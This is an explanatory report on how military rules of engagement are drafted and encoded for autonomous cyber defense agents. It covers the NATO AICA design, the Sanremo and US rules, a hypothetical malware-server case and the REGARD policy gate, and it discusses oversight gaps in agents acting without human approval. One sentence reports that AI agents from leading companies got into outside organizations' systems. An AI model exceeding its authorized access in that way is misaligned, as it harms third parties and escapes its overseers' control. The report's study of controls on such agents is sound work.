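# Encoding Rules of Engagement for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents

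## What rules of engagement are and what cyber defense agents do

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a government or senior command that tell a military force when, where and how it may act against an opponent, and who may approve the action. A warship's ROE might let the captain fire a warning shot at an approaching boat but leave the decision to sink it to an admiral ashore. Armed forces have written such orders for ships, aircraft and infantry for decades, and some now have to write them for software. An autonomous cyber defense agent is software that detects an intrusion, chooses a response and carries it out without a person approving each step. It can finish before an officer has opened the first alert, so any limit the officer would have set must be written beforehand in a form the software can follow.

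### Orders, law and policy

International law and a state's own statutes set the outer limit of what its forces may do. ROE can add restrictions but cannot authorize anything the law forbids. For example, if the law allows an attack on a bridge that an enemy army is using, ROE may still prohibit it because the government wants the bridge standing after the war. A permission in the ROE means that the commander accepts this kind of action in general, but somebody still has to judge whether the particular action, against this target at this moment, is lawful. In a human force, the officer on the spot makes that judgment. Much of the difficulty in encoding ROE is deciding who or what makes it when the actor is a program.

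Policy is less specific than either. A government may have a policy of not escalating a dispute with a neighbor, but an operator cannot work out from that which addresses to block. ROE turn the policy into a permission or a prohibition for a named force. ROE can also serve purely military purposes, such as leaving an intruder alone for a week to watch what he does. Orders often omit the reason, so an agent that has only the order cannot determine whether a prohibition comes from law, diplomacy or a military plan.

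Computer security firms also use the term "rules of engagement" in commercial penetration testing, where a company hires specialists to break into its own systems. Before the test, the two sides agree on a document that lists the systems the testers may touch, the hours they may work, the techniques they may use, and whom to call if a system fails. The owner consents to all of this. Military ROE have to cover opponents and bystanders who have not consented, and they depend on judgments that a penetration tester never has to make, such as whether an act was hostile. These judgments are much harder to encode in software than a list of permitted systems.

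### The law behind the orders

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols, and from the settled practice of states. A separate body of law governs whether a state may resort to force at all. Two duties under the law of armed conflict matter most for cyber defense. Distinction requires a force to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both duties apply only during an armed conflict, but ROE must also work outside one, where most intrusions into military networks happen. The relevant law there is that of sovereignty and each country's own computer crime statutes.

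The drafters of those treaties did not have computer networks in mind. The best-known attempt to work out how existing law applies to them is the *Tallinn Manual*, which groups of experts wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. The first edition (2013) covered cyber warfare, and the second (2017) added peacetime operations. The manual does not bind states, and according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the second edition gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any government. A third edition is under way. In the University of Reading's announcement, the project's director, Michael Schmitt, explained that states were increasingly taking their own positions on how the law governs cyber activity. In 2021 CCDCOE asked experts around the world to propose changes to the 2017 rules. There is no sign that the new edition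 has appeared. A May 2026 survey of the field from The Hindu, which Ujiyari's *Cyber Warfare is Outpacing Global Legal Accountability* (2026) reproduces, still lists only the first two. The current text, from 2017, predates the agents now in use.

### How a cyber defense agent works

Engineers usually describe such an agent as a loop that monitors, analyzes, plans and acts. The most detailed military version comes from a NATO research group that ran from 2016 to 2019. The group drew on scientists from 11 countries, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out the group's design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They assumed a vehicle, vessel or drone whose computers the enemy has already infected. Jamming may have cut its radio link,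 and any crew on board has neither the time nor the skill to fight malware, so the agent has to work alone.

The agent monitors the system and itself, collecting data such as a changed file, a scan of the network's ports, or a signal that someone has opened a decoy web page. It compares this data with stored patterns of healthy and degraded states, and starts planning if the data match a degraded state. It first searches its repertoire for responses that could repair the situation. An action selection component then ranks them by factors such as cost, speed and risk, removes those that do not fit, and adds preparatory steps. Finally, the agent sends the orders, checks whether each one went through, and checks separately whether the system changed as intended. Learning supports this loop, as does negotiation with other agents or a human operator.

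The group illustrated this with agents defending a vehicle in for maintenance, all of whose actions take place inside the vehicle. Malware enters through the maintenance computer and scans for the battle management system, which the crew uses to get orders and track friendly and enemy forces. An agent on the first infected subsystem notices the scan and alerts the agents on the others. The malware still gets into the battle management system and changes a configuration file, but the agent there notices because no maintenance was scheduled then. By the time the malware tries the radio, the agent there has set it to refuse all configuration changes made without special privileges. The agents then isolate their subsystems and begin recovery while the maintenance crew looks for the cause.

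The agent may have to delete or quarantine software. Kott and colleagues allowed such destructive action only under ROE and only on the computer where the agent resides. The agent may copy itself to another machine only in exceptional, well-specified conditions, and only from one friendly computer to another. Even with these limits, they accepted that it might break the computer it was defending or delete important data, a risk they would weigh against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. It is less clear how the agent is to observe its ROE. The architecture's table of components has entries for goals, stealth and learning but none for ROE. The closest match is in action selection, which trims each plan to fit "execution constraints and requirements". An ROE measure could presumably be added there as another constraint.

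The group's designs also gave people a smaller part than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on the group's 2017 workshop, where two participants proposed a sequence of decision methods. The agent first looks for a known pattern that it can act on directly. If that fails, it applies machine learning on the spot, then asks a human operator, then works out the likely consequences of several moves as a chess program would, and finally falls back on a preset fail-safe. Every proposal goes through a review stage. The agent skips the operator step if it has no link to an operator or no time to ask. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) states that "human control will often be impossible". Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the agent does when nobody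 answers. The workshop's options ranged from taking no action, through acting on weaker evidence than usual, to self-destruction, and its participants thought that no single choice would suit every mission.

### Inside the network and outside it

US military doctrine divides defensive cyber operations by where they take effect. Internal defensive measures stay within networks that the defender owns or is charged with defending, while response actions affect systems outside those networks. Nearly all the responses on the workshop's list are internal: shutting down a process or a whole computer, locking files, restricting traffic by direction or address, and restoring the last good state. The NATO group's limit is stricter than the doctrine's distinction, because it bars an agent from deleting anything on other computers, even those in its own network.

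The division between internal measures and response actions is based on ownership and authority, so it is a poor guide to harm. An internal measure that takes a supply system offline can do serious damage, while a response action may involve only a few packets. The division is also harder to apply in the field than on a network diagram. Kott imagined an army brigade in a large city with perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometer, many of them in civilian apartments and interacting with the brigade's own devices whether or not anyone wants them to. An agent there would need to know who owned a machine before it could apply the rule.

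### From simulators to language models

The research agents of the early 2020s learned mostly through reinforcement learning. An agent plays against an intruder on a simulated network many thousands of times and receives a numerical reward for keeping the network running. In CybORG, a simulator used in a series of public competitions, the defender chose from a few actions, such as inspecting a machine, removing a malicious process, restoring the machine from a clean copy or planting a decoy. No rule had to forbid attacking someone else's server, because the simulator didn't offer the defender that action.

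The NATO design, AICA, was tested at least once. Researchers at Argonne, a US national laboratory, ran a version of it at an event where teams defended power grids. All the teams kept their grids running, so the outcome doesn't show how much the agent contributed, but the researchers could watch it map the connections between attack patterns, traffic and target systems.

Attention has since moved to agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to tools that let them act on a computer. In 2018 Kott judged that the AI of the day could not handle a battlefield, in part because learning systems needed large numbers of labeled examples. A language model already has broad knowledge of computers and can take orders in English, which removes much of that objection, though his concern about computing power at the front still applies. For ROE, this means a commander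 can now give the agent the actual text of an order. But a language-model agent writes its own commands, and what it can do depends on its tools and access, so leaving an action off a menu no longer rules it out.

### What is in use in late 2026

The clearest public example is Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people that US Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026 to build agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed it in August. By then, the command had 17 agent-run elements searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. The task force gives each agent a job that a human already holds, such as host analyst or data engineer, and trains it to the same standard. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force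 had "mapped out" an all-agent version of a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that hunts for intruders on military networks. The agents practice in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Humans correct and retrain them, then gradually let them into the Army's part of the real network. Eubank described writing guardrails based on what human operators had learned over the years, then loosening them step by step. The Army is also buying defensive agents from industry under a pilot called IRON, or Project Griffin, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). In October it picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project, as Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

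Whether the Lexington agents count as autonomous is a matter of degree. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying in October, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may take on unsupervised. The article also reports that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. On those figures, a daily check would have to cover about three months of one officer's work. A person can look at the results but can hardly approve each step. Eubank says that none of the agents has strayed so far, but this is the command's own account, and in the same year agents from leading AI companies got into outside organizations' systems.

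A second Army program, ECHOTRIBBLE, is instead aimed at the adversary's machines. It calls for agents that move through computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. Biddle (2026) obtained a question-and-answer document for prospective contractors, quoted in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, in which the Army describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. In that document, neutralizing a target can include disabling a threat permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. The public records describe the program in milder terms but are consistent with this. According to *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), they require a tool that works "with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection. In an example from a June briefing, the software lands on a laptop, finds the other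 devices on the same network and makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

ECHOTRIBBLE is still at the procurement stage. The organizers received 65 white papers, heard five companies and picked one bid on October 8. In June they had planned on a prototype around November 23, about six months after the start of work, but there was still no contract in October, so that date was probably too early. The NATO agent copies itself only between friendly computers and takes destructive actions only on its own computer. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent, by contrast, would spread through networks that belong to someone else. Inside an air-gapped network it could not ask for permission, so it would have to carry any applicable ROE with it.

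### The server case

An invented example brings these distinctions together. Malware has infected 40 machines in a military logistics network. It takes its orders from a rented server in another country, and the same server also holds a clinic's appointment and triage records. The malware has spread to civilian computers elsewhere too. An autonomous cyber defense agent guards the logistics network and has found the infection. It has four options:

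- (A) isolate the infected machines from the rest of the network;
- (B) block the malware's traffic at the logistics network's own boundary;
- (C) send a clean-up command to the infected civilian machines elsewhere;
- (D) disable the server.

Options A and B are internal defensive measures. A stops 40 machines from handling supplies until someone repairs them. B leaves the malware in place but cuts it off from its controller, at least until the controller finds another route. C and D are response actions. C removes malware, but the agent would be running commands on computers whose owners know nothing about it. D would stop the orders at their source but could also take the clinic's records offline.

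Under the NATO group's limit, an agent installed on each of the 40 machines could delete the malware there but do nothing destructive anywhere else. This rules out D and any clean-up under C that deletes software. An agent of the ECHOTRIBBLE kind would have the means to carry out D. From inside the logistics network, though, the server appears only as an address that sends and receives traffic. The agent would know that a clinic depends on the server only if someone had told it or it had found out before acting.

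## How rules of engagement are drafted, interpreted and delegated

Someone has to decide, before any malware arrives, whether the defenders of the logistics network may touch a server that belongs to somebody else. In a military force, the defenders receive that decision as a few numbered sentences in an order. Governments keep the ROE for real operations secret, so the public knows the drafting process mainly from training handbooks. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) sets out a full procedure and a menu of rules to choose from. Serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it after finding that students on international courses often knew no ROE at all, or knew only a secret national set that they could not discuss with one another. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a later guide from the US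 Naval War College, serves the same purpose.

### From a mission to a set of rules

A planning cell drafts the ROE. Operations officers lead the cell, which also includes lawyers, policy advisers and specialists in fields such as cyberspace. The cell starts from the mission statement and lists the tasks the force must carry out. It also establishes whether the operation is part of an armed conflict, a question that political leaders generally decide after taking legal advice. In an armed conflict, the ROE must include rules on what the force may attack and how it treats neutral states.

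The cell then gathers the limits. Lawyers identify the legal basis for the operation, such as a UN Security Council resolution that imposes sanctions and lets a naval force stop ships that break them. They also check national law, since some countries restrict the use of deadly force to protect property or other people. The government may add its own limits, such as accepting less civilian harm than the law allows. Commanders say what the force needs to do its job. In a coalition, the answers differ between countries, so Cole and colleagues offer several rules for the same activity, some of them contradictory, and each country picks the ones it can accept.

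The menu consists of numbered series, one for each kind of activity. Series 23, on warning shots, runs from a prohibition (23 A) to an unconditional permission (23 D), with two narrower permissions in between. Every set of ROE must include a rule from certain series, including those on self-defense, warnings and the carrying of weapons, even if that rule only prohibits the activity. Under this procedure, even a cyber unit would need a rule on carrying weapons. If nothing on the menu fits, the drafters write a new measure under a spare number.

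Many measures contain a blank marked SPECIFY. Measure 24 B reads: "Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with (SPECIFY instructions) is permitted." Disabling fire is meant to stop a ship without sinking it. In the handbook's sample order for a naval operation, the number of a UN resolution fills the blank. A note below the measure says that the commander of the operation retains the rule, so a captain needs that commander's approval to use it. The commander can approve each use separately, or approve all uses within a set period, area or mission. The second option, a pre-authorization, is the only one that would help an agent that has to act in seconds.

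Finally, the cell checks the draft against the list of tasks, fixes any rule that would make a task impossible, and sends the result up for approval.

### Measures for computer networks

Series 131 covers computer networks and has four measures. 131 A states only that "computer network attacks are prohibited." 131 B permits such attacks once the drafters have filled in four blanks. 131 C permits "active computer network defence" against unauthorized activity in friendly networks, if a named authority approves. On the same condition, 131 D permits computer network exploitation, which means collecting information from someone else's systems.

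To permit option D in the server case, disabling the server, a drafter might complete 131 B like this:

| Blank in measure 131 B | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who must authorize the attack | The defense minister |
| Effect | Deny service for up to 24 hours |
| Target system | The program on the rented server that sends the malware its orders |
| Whose system it is | The group that controls the malware |

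The measure has no blank for other users of the target, so nothing in it would prompt a drafter who didn't know about the clinic to find out. A drafter who did know would have to mention the clinic in an amplification, the handbook's term for a line of extra guidance attached to a measure. The last blank is also awkward to fill in, because a hosting company owns the server and the group only rents it.

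Measure 131 C has just one blank, for the authority, but it is harder to apply because it requires the unauthorized activity to be inside friendly networks without limiting where the response may take effect. A generous reader could use it to justify disabling the server (D) or sending clean-up commands to civilian machines (C), while a cautious reader would stop at the network's boundary. Cole and colleagues tell commanders to ask for clarification immediately when a rule is unclear, and an officer applying this measure probably would. An agent needs a way to recognize that the rule has two readings, and it needs someone to ask.

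### Request, authorization and implementation

Once an operation is under way, the rules change by message. A commander who lacks a rule he needs sends a request up the chain, with his reasons and the likely consequences of a refusal. Higher headquarters replies with an authorization or a denial. The commander then sends an implementation message to his own force. He may add restrictions or withhold part of what headquarters allowed, but he cannot allow more. Each message repeats the complete list of rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one.

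In the handbook's worked example, a naval force is enforcing sanctions against a country called ALPHA. Warships from another country, BRAVO, harass the force, and smugglers operate from BRAVO's waters. The commander requests measure 20 D, which allows force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and a new measure, 50 F, which would let his ships enter BRAVO's waters. Headquarters grants 20 D but refuses 50 F, explaining that the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action. Because headquarters gives this reason, the commander can infer that he should probably avoid provoking BRAVO in other ways for now, and that he can ask again when the diplomacy is over.

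The opening paragraph of the example authorization also mistakenly names 20 C as the approved rule. Rule 20 C was already in force, and the list underneath gives 20 D as approved. An officer who had seen the request would know which one headquarters meant. A program that took its permissions from the opening paragraph would get the wrong rule. A program that checked both the paragraph and the list would detect the mismatch, but it would still need instructions for resolving it.

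### The US standing rules

US commanders draft rules of engagement for each mission by adding to a standing instruction that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issued in June 2005. The instruction applies to all US military operations outside US territory. Much of it is secret, but the US Army reprints unclassified parts in *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook for military lawyers, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the whole instruction in response to a freedom of information request.

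The core of the instruction is self-defense. A unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent one). Mission rules cannot remove this right or obligation, although a commander may limit how individual members defend themselves. Because the instruction gives these rights to commanders and service members, and a program is neither, an agent that acts in self-defense is presumably using its commander's authority. The commander would have to decide how much of that authority to delegate.

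A second basis for using force is a competent authority's declaration that a force is hostile. US units may then engage that force without waiting for a hostile act. They have to identify the opponent as part of it, but his behavior no longer matters unless he surrenders or is out of the fight. A rule based on identity is easier to write than one based on behavior, but it is often unclear who is behind a network intrusion.

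The instruction covers everything beyond self-defense with numbered supplemental measures in three tiers. Measures 001 to 099 need approval from the secretary of defense or the president. Combatant commanders, who each run a region or a function such as cyber operations, control measures 100 to 199. Lower commanders may use the rest unless someone above them has withheld the authority. The top two tiers mostly permit otherwise prohibited actions, while the lowest tier only restricts. A commander who tightens a rule the secretary has approved must notify the secretary, because too much caution can also defeat the policy.

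The US instruction and the Sanremo Handbook have opposite defaults for actions that the rules do not mention. The US default is permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or it needs approval from above. The Sanremo default is restrictive, so a commander may take an action that the ROE do not mention only in self-defense. For most missions inside the United States, the US instruction switches to something close to the restrictive approach, and any weapon or tactic not on the approved list needs the secretary's consent. Firewalls need a similar default for traffic that no rule mentions. An agent that applied the Sanremo default to US rules would refuse to do things its commander expected, and one that applied the US default to Sanremo rules would do things that nobody had approved. The default appears in the general instructions and not in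 the individual measures, so it is easy to lose when someone copies the measures into a prompt or a configuration file.

Little of the cyber material in the instruction is public. The readable lines of the enclosure on information operations reserve several decisions for the secretary of defense, including any offensive operation that would affect foreign safety or navigation devices in peacetime and tactical deception that involves breaking into information systems. The enclosure also lists two responses to a hostile act on a network: identifying its source, and affecting "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally using generally accepted protocols". The rented server would count as either an intermediary or an adversary system. But the censors blacked out the lines that introduce the list, so readers cannot tell who may take these actions or on what conditions. A program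 could enforce "temporarily" with a timer, but to enforce "minimally" it would have to compare its action with the others it could have taken.

### Why the wording stays open

Most of the important words in ROE have no exact definition. Under the US instruction, force in self-defense may be more intense than the attack but must not exceed what a decisive response requires. A threat must be imminent, which "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Under the Sanremo Handbook, hostile intent exists when there is a reasonable belief that an attack is coming, and force in self-defense is allowed only when gentler options have failed, are unavailable or seem insufficient. Neither text sets a distance, number or time limit for these judgments.

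The drafters had practical reasons to avoid precise rules. They cannot foresee every situation, and a precise rule applied in the wrong one can get people killed. An opponent who learned of a fixed threshold could also stay just below it. Cole and colleagues list signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon or closing to firing range, but warn that no checklist can determine whether intent is hostile. The US instruction includes the same warning about its own lists and describes ROE as a guide for commanders that "can never substitute for their sound judgment".

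The Sanremo Handbook contains one checklist, for choosing targets in an armed conflict. It has 11 steps, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions, with instructions such as "If no DO NOT ATTACK". A program could easily handle a few of the steps by looking up whether the ROE authorize the attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list and whether the ROE permit civilian damage, as long as somebody kept those records up to date. Other steps leave the user to judge whether the target contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

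Armies use training to teach soldiers what the open-ended terms in rules of engagement mean. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a soldier should first be able to explain terms such as "hostile intent" to a sergeant. The squad then practices in staged scenarios. At a mock checkpoint, role players approach calmly, become agitated and eventually start shooting. In other runs, the threat may stop at verbal abuse or spitting, or rise to a knife attack. In one exercise, a role player tries to steal ration packs. The soldiers may use some force to stop him, but not deadly force. If he then threatens to kill a soldier, deadly force is allowed, and they have to understand that its purpose is to protect the soldier, not the rations. After enough of these runs, the squad shares an unwritten understanding of what "reasonable" means.

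Soldiers also carry cards that summarize the rules in short, direct sentences. The Army warns that nobody will have time to consult a card in a crisis and that cards cannot replace training. Cards also go out of date, so the Army suggests dating each new version or printing it on a different color of paper to prevent mix-ups. Legal advisers help write the cards and the scenarios, watch the exercises and answer questions, but the commander remains responsible for the rules and the training.

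Human interpretation can also go badly wrong. O'Donnell and Kraska give two examples in *International Law of Armed Conflict and Computer Network Attack*. Before a 1981 operation off Libya, US Navy fighter pilots were ordered not to respond to signs of hostile intent, although the ROE in force allowed them to. In Beirut in 1983, a local commander's reading of the ROE led to orders that sentries keep their ammunition in their pouches to avoid accidentally shooting civilians. A truck bomb then destroyed the building they were guarding, killing 241 US service members. In both cases, the rules became stricter as they passed down the chain of command. Software could avoid some of this because every copy of an agent can receive the same text, but it would also spread a bad reading to every copy at once.

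### What an agent lacks when it has only the text

The Army advises drafters to leave strategy, tactics and safety procedures out of the ROE, and not to restate the law of armed conflict. This makes sense for human readers, who get all of this from other orders and from their training, and who need rules short enough to remember. An agent that receives only the ROE lacks the context that the drafters deliberately left out.

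A language model can make up for part of this. Its training data probably included the Geneva Conventions, and perhaps the Sanremo Handbook, and it doesn't need rules to be short to retain them. But its general knowledge will not include the classified annexes, the commander's plan or the understanding that a particular unit has built up in exercises. It will also lack the government's aim in this operation unless someone supplies it. US authorization messages have a place for that aim. In one sample, two American allies are fighting over a border, and the message sets out a US policy of neutrality before it orders forces to stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts. A later message lifts the distance limit because the fighting has died down, and orders US forces to watch a third country that may try to restart it. An agent given only the numbered measures would not be told that the distance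 limit and the surveillance task both served to keep the peace.

The second message also shows how quickly the text can go out of date. Officers number ROE messages in sequence so that everyone can tell which is the latest. An agent that has lost its radio link, as the NATO group's might, could keep acting on a permission that headquarters withdrew an hour earlier. A commander could give each permission an expiry time, but prolonged jamming would then leave the agent with no permissions. A cut-off human unit has the same problem, but its officers can at least guess from events around them that the policy has changed.

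### Who may approve a cyber operation

Navies had to solve an early version of this problem because a captain at sea could not ask for instructions. O'Donnell and Kraska trace US practice back to January 1776, when Commodore Esek Hopkins received orders to engage British raiders. If bad weather or an accident prevented him, he was to follow "such Courses as your best Judgment shall Suggest". Hopkins used that discretion to sail to the Bahamas and seize gunpowder, and Congress later censured him. The first ROE for the whole US Navy came in 1962. Rules that also covered air and land forces followed in 1986, and in 1994 they became the standing ROE. The 1994 edition hardly mentioned attacks on computer networks, but the 2000 edition had a separate part on information operations.

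O'Donnell and Kraska, writing when the 2000 edition was current, expected authority over cyber attacks to move down the chain of command. As commanders came to understand the tools, approval would pass to the heads of task forces and eventually, for proven methods, to individual units. They saw secrecy as an obstacle, because few commanders knew what the tools did, and in war games commanders preferred weapons they already trusted. They compared the tools to the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun, which the French army kept so secret before the war of 1870 that hardly any officers could work out how to use it.

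Twelve years after that edition, the US military could still block malicious software only inside its own networks or at their boundary. Nakashima (2012), in *Pentagon Seeks to Expand Rules of Engagement for Cyber-Specialists*, reported on a proposal to change this in the next revision of the standing ROE. It would let Cyber Command act in other networks, including foreign ones, if reliable intelligence showed an imminent threat that could cause deaths, severe injury or damage to national security. The conditions were so strict that some officials doubted anyone would ever use the new power. Earlier attempts to let the military defend private networks had failed because of objections from two departments. The Justice Department did not want a precedent for military action in domestic networks, and the State Department feared that the military might accidentally disable a server in a friendly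 country. Gen. Keith Alexander, who then headed Cyber Command, said that shutting down a server abroad, as in option D, would probably need the president's permission.

In October 2012, two months after that report, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20. It was secret until June 2013, when the press published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The directive required the president's approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life, major property damage, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign relations. The secretary of defense could act without that approval only in narrowly defined emergencies. The level of approval therefore depended on the predicted consequences, so in the server case an officer would have to estimate what would happen to the clinic's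 patients, and how the host country would react, before he knew whom to ask.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, whose text is still secret. In a 2020 speech, the Defense Department's general counsel said it lets the president delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive cyber operations. Under such a system, the president can approve a type of operation in advance and leave individual decisions to the department. This is roughly the first step that O'Donnell and Kraska predicted.

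It is hard to say exactly which rules are in force in late 2026. The 2005 standing ROE were still current when the Army published its handbook in 2020, so the 2012 proposal had not led to a new edition by then. Forces could also have received new cyber rules through separate classified orders. The safest reading of the public record is that commanders may defend their own networks under standing authority, and that action outside those networks requires either specific approval or an existing presidential delegation. Whether such a delegation can extend to a machine is a separate question. O'Donnell and Kraska expected authority to move down the chain of command as people came to understand the tools, but an agent that writes its own commands is harder to understand than the tools they had in mind.

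### Private companies under the August 2026 memorandum

In 2026 the US government also began to delegate cyber operations outside the armed forces. A presidential memorandum of August 12 ordered the creation of a program to let private companies carry out surveillance and disruption operations (Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The government will vet the companies, which remain "subject to the direction and oversight of the Federal Government" (memorandum, quoted in Robles, 2026, *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals*). The targets are foreign criminal groups, and hackers working for a state are off limits, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*).

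That exclusion is easy to write down but hard to apply. In the server case, a company in the program could become involved if ordinary criminals were behind the malware, but not if a foreign intelligence service directed them, and the traffic from the server might look the same either way. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about this risk of misattribution and about escalation. Software that checked targets against the rule would have to rely on someone else's finding about who the hackers worked for, including any mistake in it.

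Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, observed that the memorandum contains few details. For software agents, the most important detail is the form of approval. If officials approve every operation in writing, a company's agent can only carry out a decision that a person has already made about a particular target. If they approve a whole class of operations, the company has a pre-authorization that it could build into agents that pick their own targets.

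### Japan's approval by an outside commission

Japan has put its rules for similar operations in a public statute, an active cyber defense law that parliament passed in May 2025 and that takes effect in stages. The law allows specially designated police officers to access and disable a server used in an attack, even if the server is abroad, when leaving it alone could lead to serious harm to people's lives, health or property. An independent commission must normally approve the action first, and the officers must consult the foreign minister if the server is in another country. When there is no time for approval, they may act and notify the commission afterwards. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to take the same kind of action against especially sophisticated and organized attacks from abroad.

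Under this law, a police officer would start option D, and a commission outside his chain of command would check his decision. The emergency exception matters most for software, because an agent works so fast that there would almost never be time to get the commission's approval first. If speed alone were enough to meet the exception, prior approval would become rare. The law also gives the power to designated officers, so an agent would presumably have to act as the instrument of one of them, and that officer would have to explain to the commission afterwards why dealing with the server could not wait.

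## Ways of writing the rules for a software agent

Approved ROE are written for people, so engineers have to turn them into something a program can use. They can write conditions that a separate program checks before each action, state the rules in a formal logic, set a confidence level the agent must reach before it acts, or give a language model the rules in English. Working systems usually combine these forms, and each form has different gaps.

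### Condition-action rules in a policy gate

A condition-action rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, like a line in a firewall's configuration. A policy gate is a separate program that holds such rules and checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a gate built specifically for ROE. The gate extends AICA, the NATO group's design, and sits between the component that plans a response and the component that carries it out. For each step in a plan, the planner sends the gate the proposed action, its source and its target. The gate compares these with its rules and passes on the original action, a modified one or a refusal.

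Every rule has the same seven parts. The first four form the "if" and the last three form the "then". The right-hand column shows a rule that stops the agent from deleting anything on a website.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | The rule's name | WEB-FE-XSS-1 |
| Source | The user name or network address the action comes from | Any |
| Action | Create, read, update or delete, or the local equivalent | DELETE |
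| Scope | The resources the rule covers | "/", the whole site |
| Constraint | Allow, deny or allow-with-log | Deny |
| Final action | What happens instead of the proposed action | Return a "404" error |
| Handler | Optional code for more complicated conditions | None |

REGARD follows the Sanremo default and refuses any action that no rule covers. Panigrahi and colleagues chose this as the safer option but accepted that it makes more work for the domain expert who writes the rules, because the expert has to anticipate every action the agent may need to take.

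When two rules cover the same action, the more restrictive one wins. In the paper's example, one rule forbids deleting anything under "/users" and another allows deleting "/users/admin". When the agent proposes to delete "/users/admin", REGARD refuses. This is cautious, but it prevents anyone from writing an exception to a prohibition, and ROE contain many such exceptions. The expert could get the intended result by removing the prohibition, since REGARD would still refuse to delete the other folders by default. But then the database would no longer record that those folders were off limits, and if a colleague later added a broad permission to delete files, the agent could delete them all.

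Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrated the design on two systems with two rules each. On the website, the rules blocked all deletion and all reading of the "/admin" directory. On a network management system, they blocked connections to a name server and additions to the firewall. REGARD refused all four test actions. But because it refuses by default, it would have refused them even with an empty rule database, so the demonstrations don't show that the gate lets a useful response through. The paper's runnable program covers only the network system and has a branch for refusing an action but none for passing one on. In the server case, the firewall rule would protect the firewall from a malfunctioning agent, but it would also stop the agent from blocking the malware's traffic at the boundary (option B) if that meant adding a firewall entry.

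The program also matches rules as text. It uses YARA, a tool malware researchers use to find telltale strings in files. By default, YARA looks for a string anywhere in its input, so a rule about the address 10.10.10.20 would also match 10.10.10.200. If the rule is a prohibition, this causes an unnecessary refusal, but if it is a permission, the agent would be allowed to act on the wrong machine.

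The paper names three classes of action: those the agent may take automatically, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take. The constraint values in its examples are allow, deny and allow-with-log, which lets the action through and records it for an administrator to study later. None of these values requires confirmation. REGARD's web interface can ask an administrator for input, but no constraint value triggers the request. Adding an "ask" value would be easy, but deciding what happens during the wait is harder, because the planner sends its actions to the gate without waiting for a reply and could move on to later steps while someone is still considering an earlier one.

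This kind of gate can express any order that depends only on who acts, what they do and what they do it to. Many ROE measures also depend on an approval, a time limit or the opponent's behavior. The handler can run any code, so it could check these, but then the important part of the order would be in a program that the commander probably can't read.

Blakely, Mittal and colleagues describe a successor, REGARD-GNN, in slides also titled *REGARD*. It stores the rules in one graph with the network's computers, routers and browsers and the connections between them. A graph neural network, a model that learns from how items in a graph are connected, then predicts whether the rules allow a proposed action. This could catch a forbidden action that matches no rule word for word. But the prediction can be wrong for reasons that nobody can trace, whereas a text match gives the same answer every time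 and identifies the rule responsible. The slides list explainability and tests on a running system as future work, with evaluation results due "very soon".

### Logics of obligation and permission

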